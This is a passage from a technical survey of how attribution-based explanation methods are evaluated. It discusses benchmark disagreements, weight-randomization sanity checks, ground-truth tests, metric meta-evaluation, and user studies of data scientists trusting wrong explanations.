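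The models classify images, volumes (3D medical scans) and point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface). For each type of input, the benchmark uses three datasets and three architectures, two convolutional and one transformer. Some explainers cannot run on some models, which leaves 7,560 combinations of dataset, model, explainer and metric. Klein and colleagues scored each combination on 50 inputs.

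### How often the metrics agree

For each combination of explainer, model and dataset, Klein and colleagues used a Levene test, which compares variances, to check whether the explainer's ranks across the metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. With 17 explainers, random ranks have a variance of (17² − 1)/12 = 24, or a standard deviation of 4.9.

On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Gradient × Input, plain DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients). DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the difference back to the features. DeepLIFT SHAP combines this with Shapley values.

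Random ranks would pass this test about 10% of the time, so 27% is better than chance, but it probably overstates the agreement on faithfulness. The figure is an average weighted by the number of metrics, and the three compactness metrics, which almost always agree, can contribute up to 15 percentage points. For occlusion, the faithfulness metrics did not pass the test in a single case. (Failing the test does not prove that the ranks are random, because it has at most eleven ranks to work with and can miss moderate agreement.)

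The published ranks for images show where the disagreement comes from. The last row is calculated from them.

| Faithfulness metric | Kernel SHAP | DeepLIFT SHAP | Occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel flipping | 15 | 5 | 16 |
| Deletion | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| Insertion | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| Region perturbation | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Removal of image segments | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Standard deviation, all eleven metrics | 2.7 | 3.1 | 5.1 |

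Occlusion hid patches 50 pixels wide, so it can show which region matters but not which pixels within it. It ranks near the top when the metric removes whole regions and near the bottom when the metric removes small groups of pixels. A toolkit with a single faithfulness metric would therefore accept or reject occlusion mostly because of how much of the image the metric removes at a time.

Kernel SHAP's ranks are consistent across metrics because it ranks near the bottom on nearly every one. However, it had only ten samples to estimate the importance of about 200 patches, so its low ranks are weak evidence of how it would perform with enough samples. LIME was limited in the same way.

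Using more metrics does not always add independent evidence. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion ranked the explainers similarly, so a toolkit that combined these three would count nearly the same test three times. ROAD, which fills removed pixels with noisy estimates from the surrounding ones, correlated negatively with these three metrics.

### Compactness metrics that ignore position

The three compactness metrics agree with each other but not with how compact the maps look to people. Klein and colleagues found Grad-CAM and attention maps more localized and less noisy than most others, yet the metrics ranked them among the less compact. All three metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore its position.

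For example, suppose one heatmap spreads its attribution evenly over a solid square of 20 by 20 pixels, and another spreads it evenly over 100 pixels scattered across the image. Most people would find the square easier to read. But its entropy is ln 400 = 5.99, compared with ln 100 = 4.61 for the scattered pixels, so the scattered heatmap gets the better score. Counting the pixels above a threshold ranks the two heatmaps in the same order. Shuffling a heatmap's pixels would not change its score on any of the three metrics.

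LRP, which tends to mark few pixels, came first on all three metrics for images, and Expected Gradients came last. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice in many situations, so a toolkit that weighted these metrics heavily could reject the explainer that did best on other grounds. PnPXAI's compactness metric also sorts attribution values into bins, so it doesn't account for their position. This matters less for tables, where columns usually have no spatial arrangement.

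### Ranks instead of average scores

AutoXAI and o-MEGA combine metrics by averaging weighted scores. Klein and colleagues object that a few extreme scores can dominate such an average and that it hides disagreement. Their alternative has four steps:

1. For each metric, take an explainer's median standardized score over the inputs for each combination of model and dataset.
2. Average these medians.
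3. Rank the explainers separately on each metric.
4. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each explainer's ranks.

An invented example with three metrics shows how the results can differ. Higher scores are better, and rank 1 is best.

| Explainer | Scores | Average score | Ranks | Mean rank | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.62, 0.62, 0.10 | 0.45 | 1, 1, 3 | **1.67** | 0.94 |
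| B | 0.58, 0.58, 0.20 | 0.45 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.55, 0.55, 0.90 | **0.67** | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 | 0.94 |

C has the best average score because it scores high on the third metric, while A has the best mean rank. Ranking is safer when the third metric has an arbitrary scale, but it treats gaps of 0.04 and 0.70 alike, as one place. If the third metric were the most trustworthy, C would be the better choice. The standard deviation is the most useful addition for a toolkit because it shows users that A's lead depends on which metrics count.

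The mean rank still gives every metric equal weight, so whoever chooses the metrics also sets the weights. It also averages out disagreement between metrics, whereas Shanklin and colleagues showed that faithfulness tests can rank explanations in opposite orders because they measure different things. For a user who needs to know about one of those things, the ranks on the matching metric are more useful than the mean.

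### Settings chosen by eye

Klein and colleagues chose the explainer settings by looking at heatmaps for five inputs per dataset instead of tuning the settings automatically. They did this so that the explainers would not have an advantage on the metrics later used to evaluate them.

They then tried three reasonable combinations of settings for each of Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on ImageNet. Most scores did not change significantly, although the amount of noise in Expected Gradients did significantly change its stability and compactness scores. They conclude that the rankings are robust to reasonable settings. But the test compared scores, not ranks, covered one dataset, and left out LIME and Kernel SHAP, whose pixel grouping mattered so much in PnPXAI's liver case.

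Klein and colleagues adjusted a metric's settings when its scores barely separated the explainers, so the settings were not fully independent of the results. They stopped making these adjustments before the ranking analysis began. The adjustments make explainers easier to rank, but if several explainers are equally faithful, a metric should give them similar scores.

### Whether rankings carry over

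Klein and colleagues conclude that explainer rankings usually generalize across datasets and architectures for the same type of input, but not across input types. Their faithfulness ranks, averaged over metrics and datasets, only partly support this.

| Explainer | Images, convolutional (of 14) | Images, transformer (of 17) | Point clouds, convolutional (of 11) | Point clouds, transformer (of 14) |
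| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 3 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 9.5 | – | – |
| LRP | 11.5 | 16.5 | 5 | 13.5 |
| LIME | 14 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Expected Gradients ranks first on images for both kinds of network but last on convolutional point-cloud models, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that it is consistently among the best. Grad-CAM performs much worse when the image model is a transformer, an exception that Klein and colleagues note.

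LIME ranks last on convolutional image models but near the top on point clouds. For point clouds, it had only ten samples with which to score 1,024 points, too few to separate their effects, so the metrics may be measuring something other than faithfulness there. The results for volumes also need caution, because three different faithfulness metrics give all 17 explainers identical ranks, which suggests ties or an error.

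*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Meta-Rank, a benchmark with less encouraging results for images. Meta-Rank compares eight explainers on six convolutional architectures and four datasets: satellite images, food, indoor and outdoor scenes, and ImageNet. It measures how much accuracy falls as pixels are removed, starting with either the most or the least important. There were 26 test cases, since not every architecture was paired with every dataset.

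Duan and colleagues measured how similar two rankings were by Spearman correlation and called anything above 0.8 strong.

| What changed between the two rankings | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Architecture | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals, did very well for the VGG-19 network on ImageNet but ranked third from last for the same architecture on food images. Duan and colleagues retested four cases using the ROAD method to replace pixels and still found no strong correlation.

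The correlation is only a rough guide to whether a toolkit's recommendation would change. With eight explainers, it equals 1 − Σd²/84, where d is the difference between an explainer's positions in the two rankings. Swapping first and second place changes the winner but lowers the correlation only to 0.98. Reversing the bottom four places lowers it to 0.76, below the threshold, without changing the winner.

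*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, a 2026 position paper, cites both benchmarks as evidence against generalizing from one setup. Yet their findings on architectures and datasets conflict, and averaging probably explains much of the conflict. LATEC's comparisons average over many metrics, while each Meta-Rank comparison uses one. If an explainer ranks 1st and 17th on two metrics with one network, and 17th and 1st with another, its mean rank is 9 with both networks, even though its ranks on the two metrics have swapped. PnPXAI tunes on a single objective, so it is closer to Meta-Rank's setup.

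*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicts between earlier studies to inconsistent baselines, masking thresholds and datasets. It holds the metric settings fixed to isolate the effect of the architecture. This makes the comparison of architectures fairer, but the conclusions may not apply under other settings.

### Reusing a recommendation

Rankings were much steadier within a single training run. Duan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on satellite images and saved it after 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The rankings at 100 and 150 epochs each differed only slightly from the ranking at 200, and the ranking at 50 differed a little more. This is plausible, since later versions of a network keep most of what earlier ones learned.

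A toolkit could therefore reasonably keep its recommendation while a developer continues training the same model on the same data, especially late in training. It should repeat the comparison when the architecture or dataset changes. The checkpoint result does not cover retraining from a new random start, which can produce a network that relies on different features. The weak agreement between architectures is also a reason for caution about VirtualXAI, which recommends an explainer from a dataset's statistics without using the user's model. That finding may not carry over, however, because Meta-Rank works with images and VirtualXAI with tables.

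For a general default, Duan and colleagues combine all 26 rankings. If explainer p beats explainer q in a share P of the cases, the difference between their scores should be

κ_p − κ_q = log( P / (1 − P) )

and the benchmark finds the scores that satisfy these equations for all pairs. Gradient × Input comes first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, comes last with −3.97.

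The gap of 0.25 between the top two means that Gradient × Input would beat Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases. That is a reasonable basis for choosing which to try first, but it doesn't justify skipping the comparison on a new model. The top three explainers all multiply by a feature's value or its distance from a baseline. If the test removed pixels by setting them to zero, as is common, their lead may partly reflect the advantage that Picard and colleagues proved for such explainers on linear models.

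### Documents with text, layout and images

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of comparison to document models. They scored 13 explainers with 17 metrics on eight datasets and four transformers. The models classified documents, labelled the words in forms and receipts, and answered questions. One of them, LayoutLMv3, uses the words, their order, their position on the page and the page image.

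Occlusion, raw attention and Integrated Gradients did best across all criteria, and Saifullah and colleagues consider occlusion the most reliable. Gradient × Input, which came first in Meta-Rank, was among the worst on most metrics. Many of the differences in rank were not statistically significant, even with results from several models and datasets. A toolkit that ranks explainers on one model and a few inputs has much less evidence, so presenting a group of tied explainers would often be more honest than naming a single winner.

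Five of the faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other, showing better agreement than in LATEC. This may be partly because nearly all of them removed the same groups of features and used the same baselines as the explainers. This setup also favours explainers that work by removing features. For instance, feature ablation scores a word by how far the output falls when a baseline replaces it. Faithfulness estimation, one of the metrics, is the correlation between the attributions and these falls, so feature ablation should get a perfect score by construction.

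Saifullah and colleagues judged two metrics unusable:

- Monotonicity gives 1 if the output rises at every step as features return in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. A single small dip was enough for a 0, and most of the scores were 0.
- Infidelity, in the version with a noisy baseline, gave almost the same score to all explainers except the two attention methods.

A toolkit that rescales every metric to a common range before adding them up could turn tiny differences between explainers into large ones. It should first check that the differences on each metric are larger than that metric's noise.

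Even the three best explainers produced contradictory explanations of the same model. The table shows the share of each explainer's top 10% of features that came from the page image when LayoutLMv3 classified documents.

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Raw attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RVL-CDIP | 18% | 59% | 83% |
| Tobacco3482 | 74% | 53% | 100% |
| DocLayNet | 31% | 70% | 98% |

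For RVL-CDIP, a user would get opposite answers about whether the model relies mainly on the text or on the page image, depending on which explainer the toolkit presented. Raw attention cannot score word order or layout separately, which may inflate the share it assigns to the image. However, Integrated Gradients and occlusion can score all four kinds of input (text, word order, layout and image) and still give different answers.

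### Text and tables

In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared eight explainers on a film-review classifier. DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness, Integrated Gradients on compactness and SHAP on plausibility, so the recommendation could depend on how much weight each quality gets.

The four benchmarks also each have a different leader for faithfulness:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Leader for faithfulness |
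| --- | --- | --- |
| LATEC | Images | Expected Gradients |
| Meta-Rank | Images | Gradient × Input |
| DocXEval | Documents | Occlusion |
| EvalxNLP | Film reviews | DeepLIFT |

The candidate lists explain some of this, since Meta-Rank included neither Expected Gradients nor occlusion. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) likewise finds that no attribution method dominates on tabular data. It argues that automated machine-learning systems should show users the choice of explainer and how faithful each one was in tests, instead of fixing one by convention.

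Showing users the measured faithfulness matters because an explainer can rank the same on two datasets but be much less faithful on one of them. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that perform about equally well. On California house prices, a rank correlation that measures faithfulness averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, where random attributions score about 0. On wine quality, which has 11 correlated chemical features, SHAP averaged 0.29 and LIME 0.31. LIME ranks first on both datasets, so a user shown only the name of the top explainer would not know that its score on wine quality is less than half its score on house prices.

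## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Benchmarks can show that two metrics disagree but not which one to believe, because nobody knows how the networks reach their outputs. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing tests in which they know at least part of the right answer beforehand. If they replace a network's weights with random numbers, its explanations ought to change. If they train a network so that it has to rely on one object in a picture, a faithful heatmap ought to highlight that object. Such tests can expose explanations that look sensible but don't reflect the model.

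### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, computed heatmaps for trained image networks, then randomized the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. A heatmap that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even when every weight was random.

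The unchanged heatmaps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. The outline of a bird seems a reasonable explanation for the label "bird". PnPXAI's recommender offers Guided Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, and none of the toolkit's four default image metrics involves changing the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained one network on the true labels and another on shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorizing the examples. An explainer that gives both networks the same heatmap reveals nothing about how the images relate to the labels. To run this test on a finished model, a toolkit must train another one. According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), the test is extremely time-consuming because networks are slow to fit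 random labels and need separate training settings to do so.

Scrambling the weights requires only a copy of the network, and Quantus automates it. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes using Quantus's three modes, which scramble from the output down, from the input up, or one layer at a time.

The result can depend on how the software processes the attribution. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so features with large values tend to get large attributions whatever the weights are. For f = 3a + 2b + c at the input (10, 1, 0), replacing the weights with −1, 2 and −3 has this effect:

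| Weights | Attributions of a, b, c | Order by absolute value | Order by signed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 2, 0 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| −1, 2, −3 | −10, 2, 0 | a, b, c | b, c, a |

The explanation seems not to depend on the model when it is judged by absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern on real networks with Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. The bird remained visible in the explanation after they randomized several blocks of layers, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients after randomizing just the last layer. A toolkit should therefore test the version of the attribution it displays, because users who are shown only absolute values cannot see the signs that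 would reveal the change.

### Why more change is not always better

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that ranking explainers by how much their heatmaps change when a model's weights are randomized favors noisy explainers. A common measure of change is structural similarity, which is close to zero when two heatmaps have no covariance, as with two heatmaps of random numbers. A method that returns fresh noise every time therefore looks extremely sensitive to the weights. The same effect helps plain gradients, which resemble noise in deep networks.

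A faithful heatmap also shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers have random weights. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't use it, so its pixels should stay unimportant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time.

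Skip connections preserve even more of the original behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. LRP's heatmap hardly changed, and a larger change would have made it less faithful to the network.

In occlusion tests by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. Yet guided backpropagation does worse than all three on the weight-randomization test. Occlusion creates unnatural inputs, so this conflict doesn't prove the randomization test wrong. The proof about noise is the stronger objection. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects an explanation at all, but not which of two passing explainers is better. A toolkit could therefore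 use the test to reject explainers, but it should not optimize the test score, because that would tend to select the noisiest settings.

A wrong explanation method can also pass this test easily. For f = 3a + 2b + c, a program that returned the weights in reverse order, (1, 2, 3), would be wrong, but its output would still change with every new set of weights.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the score in two ways. Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") averages heatmaps over about 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. Gradient methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. Efficient MPRT doesn't compare heatmaps directly. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much the entropy ξ of the attribution values rises:

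score = ( ξ(after) − ξ(before) ) / ξ(before)

The test relies on a random network's heatmap being less orderly than a trained network's. Pure noise now scores about zero, since it is equally disorderly before and after the weights are randomised, but LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still scored slightly lower in some settings. Like the compactness metrics, the score also ignores position. If new weights turned the attribution (3, 2, 1) into (1, 3, 2), the explainer would score zero even if it had followed the model perfectly.

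The new score changed the rankings considerably and put guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also found that every explainer's output changed to some degree, so all of them passed a yes/no test, including guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018. A toolkit would need a threshold for how much change is enough, and guided backpropagation could pass or fail depending on that threshold. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since Efficient MPRT needs only two explanations per input.

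### Training a model on a known cue

To find out whether an explanation is correct, researchers need a model whose reasoning they know. Nauta and colleagues describe a white-box check, which applies an explainer to a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. The explanation is then compared with the model's reasoning. Toolkit developers could run this check automatically before every release. It would catch programming errors and some bad default settings, but it provides little evidence about large networks, where explainers that agree on simple models often give different explanations.

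Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built reference explanations for a larger network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. Each of the 10,000 images shows three to ten objects of varying shape, size, colour and material, placed at random on a plain grey surface. Because software generates both the scenes and the questions, it can also identify which objects each answer depends on. Masks mark these objects for 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions, which can involve comparing, counting or locating objects.

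A heatmap is much less likely to match these masks by chance than to match PnPXAI's liver masks, because the same image has different masks for different questions. An edge detector or a heatmap that always highlights the centre would therefore do badly. The test also uses unaltered images, without the grey patches or blurring of a deletion test. The background is always the same, so the network can't use it as a clue, whereas a classifier trained on photographs may label an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep.

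Even so, the masks mark the objects the question is about, which may differ from those the network uses. To answer "What colour is the small cube?", a network may have to examine the other objects to rule them out. A heatmap that assigns them some attribution could therefore be faithful and still score lower. Arras and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring only that most of the attribution fall on the target. A toolkit could use the scenes to test its explainers on a reference network, but not on a user's own model, such as a tumour classifier.

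*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test that keeps the images the same but changes which features the model has to use. In one version, each image contains a shape and a handwritten digit. One network learns to identify the shape and another the digit. The heatmaps from plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from a random network's. Guided backpropagation therefore passed, which suggests that its earlier failure was partly due to the images. When every picture has one large object in the middle, trained and random networks may both respond mainly to that object.

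### When the answer key describes the data

An answer key can be wrong because the network learned something the test's designers did not intend. Suppose two columns of a synthetic dataset predict the label equally well. The key lists the column the designers used to generate the labels, but the network may rely on the other, and then a faithful explanation fails the test. Nauta and colleagues recommend checking the model's accuracy for signs that it learned the intended reasoning. In this example, high accuracy doesn't show which column the network used, because both lead to the same predictions. Accuracy is much better evidence in the test with shapes and digits if the designers pair them at random, because a network that looks only at the digit can then identify the shape no better than chance.

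Even when the model is fully known, comparing an explanation with the answer key can go wrong. Benchmarks often use a linear model's weights as the key and check whether an explanation gives the features the right signs and order. Rawal and colleagues take a linear model of two features with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Any explanation with two positive values, the first larger than the second, gets a perfect score. The score also stays the same if the model changes. The table shows how the explanation (0.7, 0.3) scores against four models that Rawal and colleagues mention, with cosine similarity added for comparison.

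| Model's weights | First weight divided by second | Signs and order | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.3 | Perfect | 1.00 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 99 | Perfect | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.98 | 1.01 | Perfect | 0.93 |
| 0.02, 0.01 | 2 | Perfect | 1.00 |

Part of the problem is that these scores use only signs and ranks. Cosine similarity accounts for the relative sizes and does distinguish the second and third models from the first.

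A better formula would not fix the other part of the problem, which is that the answer key is the same for every input. At the input (1, 10), with a baseline of zeros, the two features of the original model contribute 0.7 and 3. SHAP would correctly rank the second feature first, but a benchmark that used the weights as its answer key would count this as an error because the first feature has the larger weight.

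Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for metrics:

- Local contextualization: when the input changes, the metric should not always favour the same explanation.
- Model relativism: when the model changes, the metric should not always favour the same explanation.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

Comparisons with a fixed answer key violate the first two principles. PGI and PGU violate the last, on-manifold evaluation, because they perturb the input. This last principle is the most debatable, since an auditor may want to know how a model would treat an unusual applicant, and data about ordinary applicants may not show this.

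### Predicting the output from the top features

AXE, the metric that Rawal and colleagues designed to satisfy all three principles, measures whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For each row of a table, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest absolute attributions.
2. Remove all other columns from the dataset.
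3. Find the k rows closest to this one in the remaining columns.
4. Predict the model's output for this row from its outputs for those k rows.

The score is the share of rows for which the prediction is right. A toolkit can also repeat the calculation for every n and use the area under the resulting curve. (It should leave the row itself out of the search, because with k = 1 the row would be its own nearest neighbour and every explanation would score well.)

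Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. For the point (2, 2), if an explanation ranks the first feature highest, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where every point has output 1, so the score is about 1. If it ranks the second feature highest, they come from the two upper clusters, where only half the points have output 1, so the score is about 0.5. PGI gives both explanations zero unless its noise is strong enough to push the point across the boundary, and noise that strong makes many of the noisy points unlike the data.

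AXE also passed the test on all ten adversarial models used to test PGI and PGU. It scored explanations that named the protected attribute at least 0.19 higher than those that named a decoy. However, these models suit AXE because a single feature determines the prediction.

The diabetes prediction on which four explainers disagreed is a harder case. With four features and five neighbours, AXE gave SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. These figures appear to be shares of the five neighbours, in which case SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one patient. The scores also don't show whether body mass index counted for or against the diagnosis, because AXE discards the signs of the attributions.

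The most serious limit is that a feature can predict the output even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model flags a patient when at least two of three tests are abnormal. The dataset also has a column that counts the abnormal tests, which the model doesn't use. If each test is independently abnormal half the time, any one test predicts the output 75% of the time, and the count predicts it every time. With n = 1, an explanation that names the unused count therefore scores 1, while one that names a test the model uses scores only 0.75. Hsia and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they used the word-count trick against EVAL-X.

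AXE would still be easy to add to a toolkit. It needs a dataset and the model's outputs, but no weights, retraining or known correct explanations. Because it doesn't alter any inputs, it could serve as a held-out check after a search that used deletion scores. Rawal and colleagues limit it to tabular data, where similar values in a few columns are usually meaningful, unlike similar values in a few pixels of an image.

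### Comparing equally accurate models

Software testers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how its outputs should relate. For instance, a program that calculates sines should return the same value for x and π − x. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* applies this idea to SHAP and LIME. The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest. This left 16 boosting models (which add up many small decision trees) for California house prices, and 27 boosting and other tree models for wine quality. They shifted one feature at a time on 50 test inputs and checked five relations. The table shows how often each relation failed.

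| Expected relation | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The top-ranked feature affects the output more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model reacts more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
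| Features with attributions near zero have little effect on the output or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explainers usually identified a feature that mattered, especially for house prices. The sizes of their attributions were much less reliable, and over a quarter of the features they rated as irrelevant did matter.

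The results for models with different top features matter most to someone comparing models. The relation has two conditions, one for each model, so it would fail 75% of the time if each condition held by chance half the time, and the observed failure rates are close to that. If SHAP gives different top features for two equally accurate models, a user therefore has little reason to conclude that the models work differently.

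LIME almost always named the same top feature for every model. The study does not show whether that feature really dominates in all of them or LIME hides the differences between them.

Shifting every feature by the same amount also favours slopes over Shapley values, as AutoXAI's noise-based infidelity metric does. The shift may therefore explain some of LIME's small lead.

A toolkit could automatically check the relations that involve only one model. Checking the others requires several models of similar accuracy, so the toolkit would need the user's training data and time to train those models.

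### Testing the metrics themselves

Toolkit developers have many metrics to choose from, and Dembinsky and colleagues sorted those they found in 362 publications into 41 groups. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, which tests metrics without needing to know the right explanation. It disturbs the input or the network's weights and scores the explanations again. A metric's scores and its ranking of explainers should stay about the same if the disturbance is too small to change the predicted class, but the scores should be clearly different and worse if the class changes. To disturb the weights, MetaQuantus multiplies each one by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of, for example, 0.001 for a small disturbance or 2 for a large one.

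The overall result is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1. Two measure how similar the score distributions are before and after small disturbances, and how different they are after large ones. The other two are in the last columns of the table, averaged over disturbances to the input and to the weights. The results are for ImageNet and three explainers.

| Metric | Closest measure used with PnPXAI | Overall | Ranks unchanged after a small disturbance | Score worse after a large disturbance |
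| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel flipping | ABPC | 0.70 | 71% | 72% |
| Faithfulness correlation | MuFidelity | 0.48 | 34% | 51% |
| Max-sensitivity | Sensitivity | 0.61 | 93% | 23% |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.56 | 100% | 17% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Overlap with liver masks | 0.58 | 76% | 47% |
| Weight randomization | None | 0.70 | 96% | 63% |

Faithfulness correlation's ranking of three explainers for a single image was no steadier than random shuffling, which leaves each explainer in its old position a third of the time. One likely cause is that the metric removes a random set of pixels each time. MuFidelity also relies on random removals, so its rankings need the same check, although averaging over many images should make them steadier.

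Relevance mass accuracy often did not get worse when the disturbance was large. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large masks, which let almost any heatmap score well.

It is unclear whether a faithfulness score should fall when the network is damaged, because the new explanation describes the damaged network and may do so accurately. A metric that correctly gave such an explanation a high score would lose points in MetaQuantus.

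Hedström and colleagues also warn that a reliable metric need not be valid. For example, a "metric" could ignore the explanation and return the network's confidence in its original prediction. Small disturbances would hardly change that confidence and would leave all explainers tied, while large ones would almost always lower it. This metric would probably get a higher overall result than any in the table.

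MetaQuantus is still useful for comparing versions of the same metric. When Hedström and colleagues later applied it to the weight test (MPRT), the original version ranked first in none of 16 comparisons. Efficient MPRT ranked first in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven, often by small margins.

A toolkit could run MetaQuantus on a user's own image classifier before choosing an objective. If it applies five small and five large disturbances to the input, and the same number to the weights, each explanation needs 20 extra rounds of scoring. This is practical for a few images, and it would let the toolkit reject a metric whose rankings are no better than chance before the optimizer runs hundreds of trials with it.

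## Studies of people who use automatically chosen explanations

Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who misreads it. User studies can show how often this happens, whether people notice when an explanation is wrong, and whether explanations improve their decisions. Few such studies test automatically chosen explanations, so most of the evidence comes from people using standard explainers such as SHAP.

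### PnPXAI's user survey

Kim and colleagues surveyed 31 machine-learning developers and researchers from five graduate research groups and one company. The participants tried PnPXAI's web interface on an image classifier. They rated the convenience and usefulness of four features from 1 to 5, and ranked the features by how much each set PnPXAI apart from other tools.

| Feature | Satisfaction (higher is better) | Importance rank (lower is better) |
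| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic detection | 4.06 | 2.35 |
| Recommendation | **4.13** | **1.90** |
| Tuning of settings | 3.94 | 2.32 |
| Evaluation | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Recommendation came first on both measures, but the satisfaction scores differ by only 0.19 at most, and each has a margin of 0.13 to 0.16 (probably a standard error). If everyone had ranked the features from 1 to 4, the mean ranks would add up to 10. They add up to 8.83, so some participants probably gave several features the same rank.

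Of the 27 participants who had used explainers before, 70% said explanations are hard to trust, 52% said they are hard to understand, and 48% said explainers are hard to find and apply. PnPXAI clearly makes explainers easier to find and apply, but this was the least common of the three complaints. The survey provides little evidence that PnPXAI makes explanations easier to trust. Some users said its metrics and tuning made the explanations more reliable, but the survey did not test this, and people can be satisfied with a convenient toolkit even if its explanations are unfaithful.

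The survey also did not compare PnPXAI with another tool, and its participants knew more about machine learning than the non-experts PnPXAI is meant to help. A more informative study would give people a model with a known shortcut and compare how many find the shortcut using PnPXAI with how many find it using a fixed default explainer.

### Wrong explanations that data scientists accepted

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether people notice wrong explanations by observing data scientists who used either the SHAP package or a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up separate functions of each feature, so users can plot the model itself and don't need an explainer.

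In the first part, 11 data scientists examined a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four participants noticed something was wrong. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect, did not know why, and decided it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7.

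The second part was a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important, as they might with a very unfaithful explainer. The two groups found the explanations about equally reasonable and the model about equally ready for deployment.

The rearranged charts did lower people's confidence in the model, so they probably noticed that something was odd. But they blamed the model, which was the same in both groups, rather than the explanation. If a toolkit chooses an unfaithful explanation, its users may similarly waste time trying to fix a sound model.

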